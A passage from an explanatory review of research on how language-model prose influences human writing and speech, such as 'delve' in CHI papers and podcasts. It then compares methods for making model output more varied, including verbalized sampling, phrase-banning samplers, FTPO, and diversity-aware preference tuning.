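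The researchers compared the three conferences before 2024 with the three from 2024 to 2026. Average word length rose from 5.36 to 5.63 letters, the largest shift between any two such periods in the conference's history. The typical paper's score on the Flesch readability scale, where lower scores mean harder text, fell by 4.0 points from 2020 to 2023 and by 9.7 points from 2023 to 2026.

These changes began around 2021, so AI can't have started them. Kosch and colleagues conclude that AI accelerated an existing trend. That is plausible, but the conference also nearly tripled in size between 2022 and 2026, which brought in many new authors. It had abolished its page limits in 2021, though word length rose about as much in short papers as in long ones.

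Kosch and colleagues also conclude that the prose did not become more uniform, based partly on a 19% rise in the range of vocabulary within each paper. This is weak evidence against convergence, because every paper could use a wider range of words and they could still all use the same ones. In the experiment with Indian and American writers, AI help increased the variety of words in each Indian text while making the writers' prose more alike.

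Their better test measures how much phrasing papers share. For each year, they repeatedly drew 25 papers, cut each to its first 2,000 words, and calculated the share of distinct four-word sequences that appeared in at least two of the papers. The share stayed between 0.37% and 0.41% from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and fell back to 0.39% in 2026. The small rise began three years too early for ChatGPT to have caused it, and it disappeared when AI use was probably at its highest. This is fairly good evidence that these papers did not converge in their phrasing, though they might have converged in structure or argument.

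Two mistakes nearly changed this result. At first the researchers compared more papers in some years than in others, and a larger set of papers shares more phrases by chance. They also left in the publisher's copyright notice, which appeared in 20 of the 25 papers drawn for 2020 and accounted for that year's most widely shared phrases.

In 2024, CHI papers that never mentioned language models used "delve" 0.59 times per 10,000 words, compared with 0.76 in papers that did. Quoted AI output therefore doesn't explain the rise in AI vocabulary at CHI. Writers or their tools were using the word in ordinary prose, but the counts can't show whether a model wrote the sentences, edited them or influenced the people who wrote them.

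### Spoken English

Unscripted speech is a better place than writing to look for habits people have picked up, because a model can't write or edit it. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed transcripts of 824,634 podcast episodes, in a dataset that now extends to April 2026. They kept only episodes with real exchanges between speakers and used a classifier to exclude those that sounded scripted.

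They used a synthetic control to project how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. The control is a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses, and the mix's combined frequency had closely followed that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release. Unlike extending the earlier trend in a straight line, this method allows for changes that affect many words at once, such as a change in the kinds of podcast people make.

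Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology episodes than the control predicted, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 63%. The increase was about 30% in education and business podcasts, though the education result narrowly missed statistical significance. Sports podcasts showed no increase.

Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common relative to their controls. Some speakers may have been discussing "delve" as a sign of AI writing, but that can't explain the wider pattern. The researchers found no such rise when they repeated the analysis with false release dates from before ChatGPT.

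The most likely explanation is that people are picking up AI habits, but they could have read the words in AI-written articles or heard them from other speakers rather than learned them from a chatbot. Some may also have used AI-written notes to prepare for a recording. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (2024) compared conference talks with abstracts from the same group of researchers and found that AI vocabulary had affected the talks less. One would expect this if people pick up only some of the words that models put in their papers.

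An experiment by Yakura and colleagues shows that people can learn words directly from a chatbot. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with an AI that used one of two synonyms, chosen at random, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the AI's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people noticed anything about the AI's choice of words.

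The random choice of synonym makes this good causal evidence, but only for an effect that lasts a few minutes. People copy words from human conversation partners to a similar degree. Chatbots may differ in that millions of people talk to the same few. That could lead to convergence, but the podcast study measured only how often people used particular words, not whether speakers had become more alike.

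### Writers who move away from AI style

An average can hide individual changes in opposite directions. Doshi and Li (2025), in *Writing in Symbiosis*, followed 2,100 people who posted on Discord both before and after ChatGPT's release. They classified 18% as moving towards AI style and 21% as moving away from it. Another 41% largely kept their own style while writing more about AI, and the rest fitted none of these groups.

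If these figures are right, the writers as a whole did not converge on AI style, but the measure of AI style is questionable. Doshi and Li measured how much better the base model Llama 3 8B predicted each text than GPT-2 did, an older model trained only on text from before 2022. They treated text with a large gap as more AI-like. But Llama could also predict a message better because the message mentions recent events or uses new slang.

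Chance alone would also raise some people's scores and lower others', and the two groups were nearly equal in size. Repeating the analysis on two periods before ChatGPT would show how many people appear to move in each direction without a chatbot to imitate or avoid.

### What happened to "delve"

"Delve" gives clearer evidence that a shift can reverse. In biomedical abstracts, "delves" was 28 times as common in 2024 as projected from earlier years. At CHI, "delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. In podcasts, it peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15% below the level predicted without ChatGPT in science and technology, and to 35% below it in a sample covering all subjects.

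Kosch and colleagues cite research by Geng and Trotta, who found that the use of several words in academic writing fell sharply soon after people identified them as signs of AI in early 2024. The use of less conspicuous words, such as "significant", kept rising. This suggests that some authors were removing words that might reveal they had used AI.

Newer models also use "delve" less. Yakura and colleagues found that GPT-5's preference for it was much weaker than that of earlier versions. Kosch and colleagues think this is the main reason for the word's decline in CHI papers, because other well-known AI words did not fall. "Underscore", for example, rose from 0.12 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.83 in 2024 and 1.23 in 2026. But it became less common in science and technology podcasts after ChatGPT's release, so its rise in CHI papers probably comes more from the models than from people's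 own vocabulary.

People say "delve" less often in unscripted conversation than they would have without ChatGPT. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once it sounded like AI. A change in the models can't directly explain this. In print, "delve" is now a poor measure of AI use. Judged by that word alone, CHI papers from 2026 would seem to contain no more AI writing than those from 2022.

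## How to make the prose more varied

Newer models use "delve" less, but losing a tic doesn't necessarily make a model's prose more varied. Another phrase may replace it, and stories with different wording can still share a plot. To test a remedy, a researcher can count the tics it targets, then check whether separate answers to the same prompt also differ more in ways it didn't target. The researcher also needs to check the quality of the writing.

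Writers can restore some variety by editing a draft themselves. The remedies below change what the model writes in the first place.

### Raising the temperature

A higher temperature also makes nonsensical tokens more likely, and the mistakes add up over a long text. If the chance that each token is nonsensical rises from 0.1% to 1%, the chance that a 300-token story contains at least one such token rises from 26% to 95%.

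In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to invent people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. More than 10% of them were named Astrid. Raising the temperature didn't solve the problem, because it sharply lowered the quality of the answers.

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) attributes the lack of variety in whole texts to badly calibrated token probabilities. Temperature can't correct this error because it never changes how tokens rank by probability. If a model gives a good name a lower probability than a nonsensical one, the good name will remain less likely at any temperature.

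### Asking for several answers

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues propose asking a model for several responses and the probability of each, for example five jokes about coffee instead of one. The most likely single joke is always the same, but the most likely set of five covers a range. They argue that asking for probabilities prompts the model to reproduce the range it learned in base training.

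The team tested this on 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, with 30 answers per prompt. The table gives the average embedding distance between answers, multiplied by 100.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Five with probabilities, after reasoning | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

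Verbalized sampling raised variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, but asking for a plain list gave 59% to 89% of that gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities added little or nothing. In its test of GPT-4o, which requested up to 100 answers to simple questions, the paper's usual list prompt scored 93% for coverage and the original verbalized sampling prompt scored 78%. A plain request in the same format as the original prompt scored 76%, so the format probably caused most of the gap.

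The probabilities may matter more for creative writing. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of stories at 2.74 for single requests, 2.76 for lists and 3.06 for verbalized sampling. For jokes, lists and verbalized sampling scored almost the same, at 2.93 and 3.01.

Most of the gain here can't be explained by the model avoiding repetition within a single list. The 30 answers came from six separate requests, so about 86% of the possible pairs compare answers from different requests. Anyone repeating the test should report those cross-request pairs separately, because a model could vary the jokes within each list and still give the same five to two users who each ask for five.

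Verbalized sampling lowered the quality scores given by a language model judge by 4.3 points for two smaller models and 2.7 for two larger ones. Asking the model to reason first removed almost all of that loss for the smaller models and slightly improved quality for the larger ones. Users can also ask for answers with a probability below a chosen threshold, and lower thresholds gave more varied answers. Zhang and colleagues estimate that their method recovers about two thirds of the base model's variety.

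### Blocking listed phrases

Someone who can see a model's token probabilities can stop it from using particular phrases. A crude way is to ban the first token of each phrase, but this also blocks unrelated words. For example, "catatonic" may consist of the tokens "cat" and "atonic", so banning it this way would block every word that begins with the token "cat".

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, describe a sampler that waits until a whole listed phrase has appeared. It then goes back to the first token of the phrase, lowers that token's probability and draws again:

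new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

The strength s runs from 0, which has no effect, to 1, which is effectively a total ban. Values in between allow a listed word when nothing else fits. At some point in an essay on tapestry weaving, "tapestry" might have a probability of 99% and "mural" 0.05%. With s at 0.2, "tapestry" falls to 0.99% but is still about 20 times as likely as "mural". The sampler discards any token less than a tenth as likely as the leading one, so it discards "mural" and keeps "tapestry".

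At full strength, the sampler removed every listed phrase from stories by Gemma 3 12B, and GPT-5 rated the resulting stories slightly higher than the originals. The sampler can also block patterns such as "It's not X, it's Y". But backtracking reduced speed by 69% with a list of 1,000 phrases and by 96% with 8,000.

To avoid this drawback, Paech and colleagues train the model itself to avoid overused words and phrases. Whenever the sampler goes back, it records the text so far, the rejected token and several plausible alternatives. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, it might reject "Elara" and record "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". Training raises the alternatives' scores until they exceed the rejected token's score by a set margin, then stops. It also penalises changes to the scores of all other tokens. The team calls this final token preference optimization (FTPO). Ordinary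 DPO has no such stopping point, so it can keep pushing the scores apart and damage the rest of the writing.

| Version of Gemma 3 12B | Listed phrases removed | Writing quality | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

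FTPO removed most of the overused phrases with little loss of quality, but lexical diversity hardly changed. The score also doesn't measure how varied the plots are. A good check is to search the retrained model's stories for overused phrases from scratch, because the original list would miss any new ones.

### When a ban creates new favourites

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, looked for new favourites among characters' names. They had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages, most of which had to include five given items in a fixed order. Their main measure is the probability that two characters picked at random share a name:

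name repetition = sum over names of c × (c − 1) / (N × (N − 1))

Here c is the number of characters with a given name and N is the total number of characters. If six of ten characters are called Elara and the other four each have a unique name, the score is 30/90, or 0.33. If the name Elara is banned and all six are called Hemlock instead, the score is still 0.33.

The table separates each model's old favourites (names given to at least 2% of its characters at the start) from all other names. It also shows what share of the names in the English stories appear in official US records.

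| Method | Repetition of old favourites | Repetition of other names | Names in US records |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.070 | 0.002 | 52% |
| Ban on the 20 most common names | 0.002 | 0.014 | 20% |
| Verbalized sampling with a running tally | 0.000 | 0.004 | 44% |

When its favourite names were banned, Gemma 3 27B named 44 characters Hemlock and 36 Fitzwilliam in roughly 200 stories. Llama 3.3 70B rarely named its characters until it was given a list of names to avoid. It then named 78 characters Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine, and its repetition score rose from 0.028 to 0.081.

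Banning names cut total repetition by more than three quarters, from about 0.072 to 0.016. Mozo Quesada and colleagues conclude that bans move the repetition to new names without removing it, which is too harsh as a general conclusion. The larger problem was that the models used strange names instead. In the German stories, the share of names found in official records fell from 43% to 9%.

A general instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't help. Repetition rose in 13 of the 20 models, although the average increase was small enough to be due to chance. In one case, the most common four-word sentence opening went from 32.5% to 53.8% of openings under the anti-cliché prompt. This was extreme, since the typical model's most common story opening made up only about 3% to 4% of openings. Still, it shows that telling a model to avoid clichés can backfire, and mentioning what to avoid may even make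 it more likely.

One method keeps a running tally of the names used across stories. The model writes each story with placeholders for the names, then suggests five sets of names with probabilities. A program chooses a set, avoiding names that are already common when it can. This cut repetition by 95% and used 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary request. Without the tally, repetition fell by 89%, but each request started with no record of earlier names, and one Qwen model still named 9% to 12% of its characters Elara throughout a run of 209 stories.

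Stories with more varied names did not have more varied plots. Removing the five items from the prompt raised the share of near-duplicate stories from 38% to 71%, regardless of how the model chose names. Changing the items in the prompt may therefore do more to vary plots than controlling names. In a blind test, three readers, one of them an author of the paper, found the stories with tallied names no more creative than the originals.

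### Rewarding rare good answers

A developer who finds the reward behind a verbal tic can remove that reward, as OpenAI did when its models kept mentioning goblins, but this fixes only one habit. To preserve variety more generally, preference tuning has to favour good answers that are unusual.

Ordinary DPO often pairs the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with the lowest-scoring one. Lanchantin and colleagues choose the pairs differently. In their main story experiment, the model writes 100 answers to each prompt and a reward model scores them. The training pair then consists of:

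- the rarest of the good answers, as the one to prefer
- the most common of the poor answers, as the one to reject

A cut-off determines which answers count as good or poor. At 30%, for example, the good answers are those in the top 30% of the range between the lowest and highest scores. One measure of an answer's rarity is the probability that the model gives it. The rest of the training is the same as in DPO.

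The paper's main result, a 74.6% increase in "story diversity" over DPO with a 6.4% drop in quality, comes from a task in which the model only listed five words for a story title. For "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and "witness" appeared 11 times. The new method's lists contained 58 different words, and none appeared more than five times.

The gain was much smaller for full stories. Each trained model supplied only the keywords, and the original Llama model wrote a one-paragraph story from them. The table shows how many different words appeared in sets of 16 stories.

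| Source of the keywords | Different words | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 766 | 0.161 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.164 |
| Rare good answers, 30% cut-off | 814 | 0.160 |
| Rare good answers, 50% cut-off | 921 | 0.153 |

At the 30% cut-off, the stories had 15% more distinct words than with DPO, but only 6% more than with the original model. The method therefore mostly prevented a loss that DPO would have caused. At the 50% cut-off, the stories had 20% more distinct words than with the original model, but quality fell by 5%. Because every story came from the same Llama model, the test doesn't show whether the new training made a model's own prose more varied.

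*Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) builds rarity into the training objective. The method measures each example's deviation, or how much it differs from other examples for the same prompt, and uses it to help the model learn more from rare, high-quality texts. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports 23% more variety and a 5% drop in quality. When a prompt described a trembling new king, GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous rulers, while the modified Llama model's stories included bear princes and an underwater setting.

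Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, train models for both quality and variety of meaning. Their method builds on determinantal point processes, which score a set of answers by the determinant of its table of similarities. For two answers with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which ranges from 0 if the answers are identical to 1 if they are unrelated.

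These methods target variety directly, so they should do more than remove known tics. But a model trained with them could use unusual words or subjects and still tell every story the same way. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) tested the emotional arc of a story and the type of opening, which the usual metrics don't measure. Both still became less varied after training designed to preserve diversity. A fair test of such a method should therefore include features not used in the training, such as plot events or rhythm.

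Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (*CreativeInstruct*, 2026) try to recover the base model's variety by teaching a tuned model to mark certain passages with a special token and write them more like a base model would. People rated the results more creative than the ordinary tuned model's in 70.3% of cases. The stories were also at least as varied as those from methods that combine several models, with no loss of quality.

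### Training on human text

The two-teacher SFT data for Olmo 3 narrowed the model's output, but text by many different people could widen it.

Skobelev and colleagues show why this should work if training succeeds. Let C be the average similarity of two answers to the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

|C for people − C for the model| ≤ √(distance from the human distribution to the model's)

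where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If two people's answers match 25% of the time and the distance is 0.01, the model's answers must match between 15% and 35% of the time. As the distance shrinks to zero, the model's variety has to approach the human level.

They trained four small chat models on answers to three opinion surveys. With more than about 3,000 examples, the median match rate was within 10% of the human rate for every model and survey. Training on smaller datasets could move the rate further from the human one. One Qwen model started close to the human level, but early in training its answers to an American survey matched more than twice as often as people's. On programming problems, training also brought the models closer to human variety, including two that had started out too varied.

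None of this was prose. The guarantee is also much weaker for long texts, because the distance adds up over the tokens. At 0.01 per token, a 500-token story has a distance of 5. The square root is about 2.2, but two similarity scores can't differ by more than 1, so the formula no longer rules anything out. A direct test would train a model on stories by many people who answered the same prompts, then compare how varied its stories and theirs are on new prompts.

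*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) further trains a base model on a varied collection of creative writing before applying reinforcement learning. The reasoning is that reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already write.

### Models trained on one author

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested how training on human prose affects quality. They asked writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words, and gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions and sample passages. They also trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using that author's complete works. They cut the books into short passages, used GPT-4o to describe each one, and trained each copy to write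 the passages from their descriptions.

The 28 writers and 516 other college-educated readers compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they chose the AI excerpt. The figures for the prompted models are calculated from the paper's odds ratios.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Models trained on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
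| Trained writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

Training a model on a single author reversed the trained writers' preference, at a median cost of $81 per author. It also seems to have removed many of the usual tics. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of those from the author-trained models. Clichés had explained part of the trained writers' dislike of detectable AI text, but they no longer had a measurable effect. The author-trained models may still have had tics that Pangram missed.

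The study doesn't show whether the training restored variety. Each author's model wrote only one excerpt, from a detailed description of what should happen in it. Thirty such models would probably write in a wider range of styles than one assistant, but each might still repeat itself. To test this, one could have each model write several excerpts from the same description and check whether they vary as much as the three human excerpts that the researchers collected for each author.
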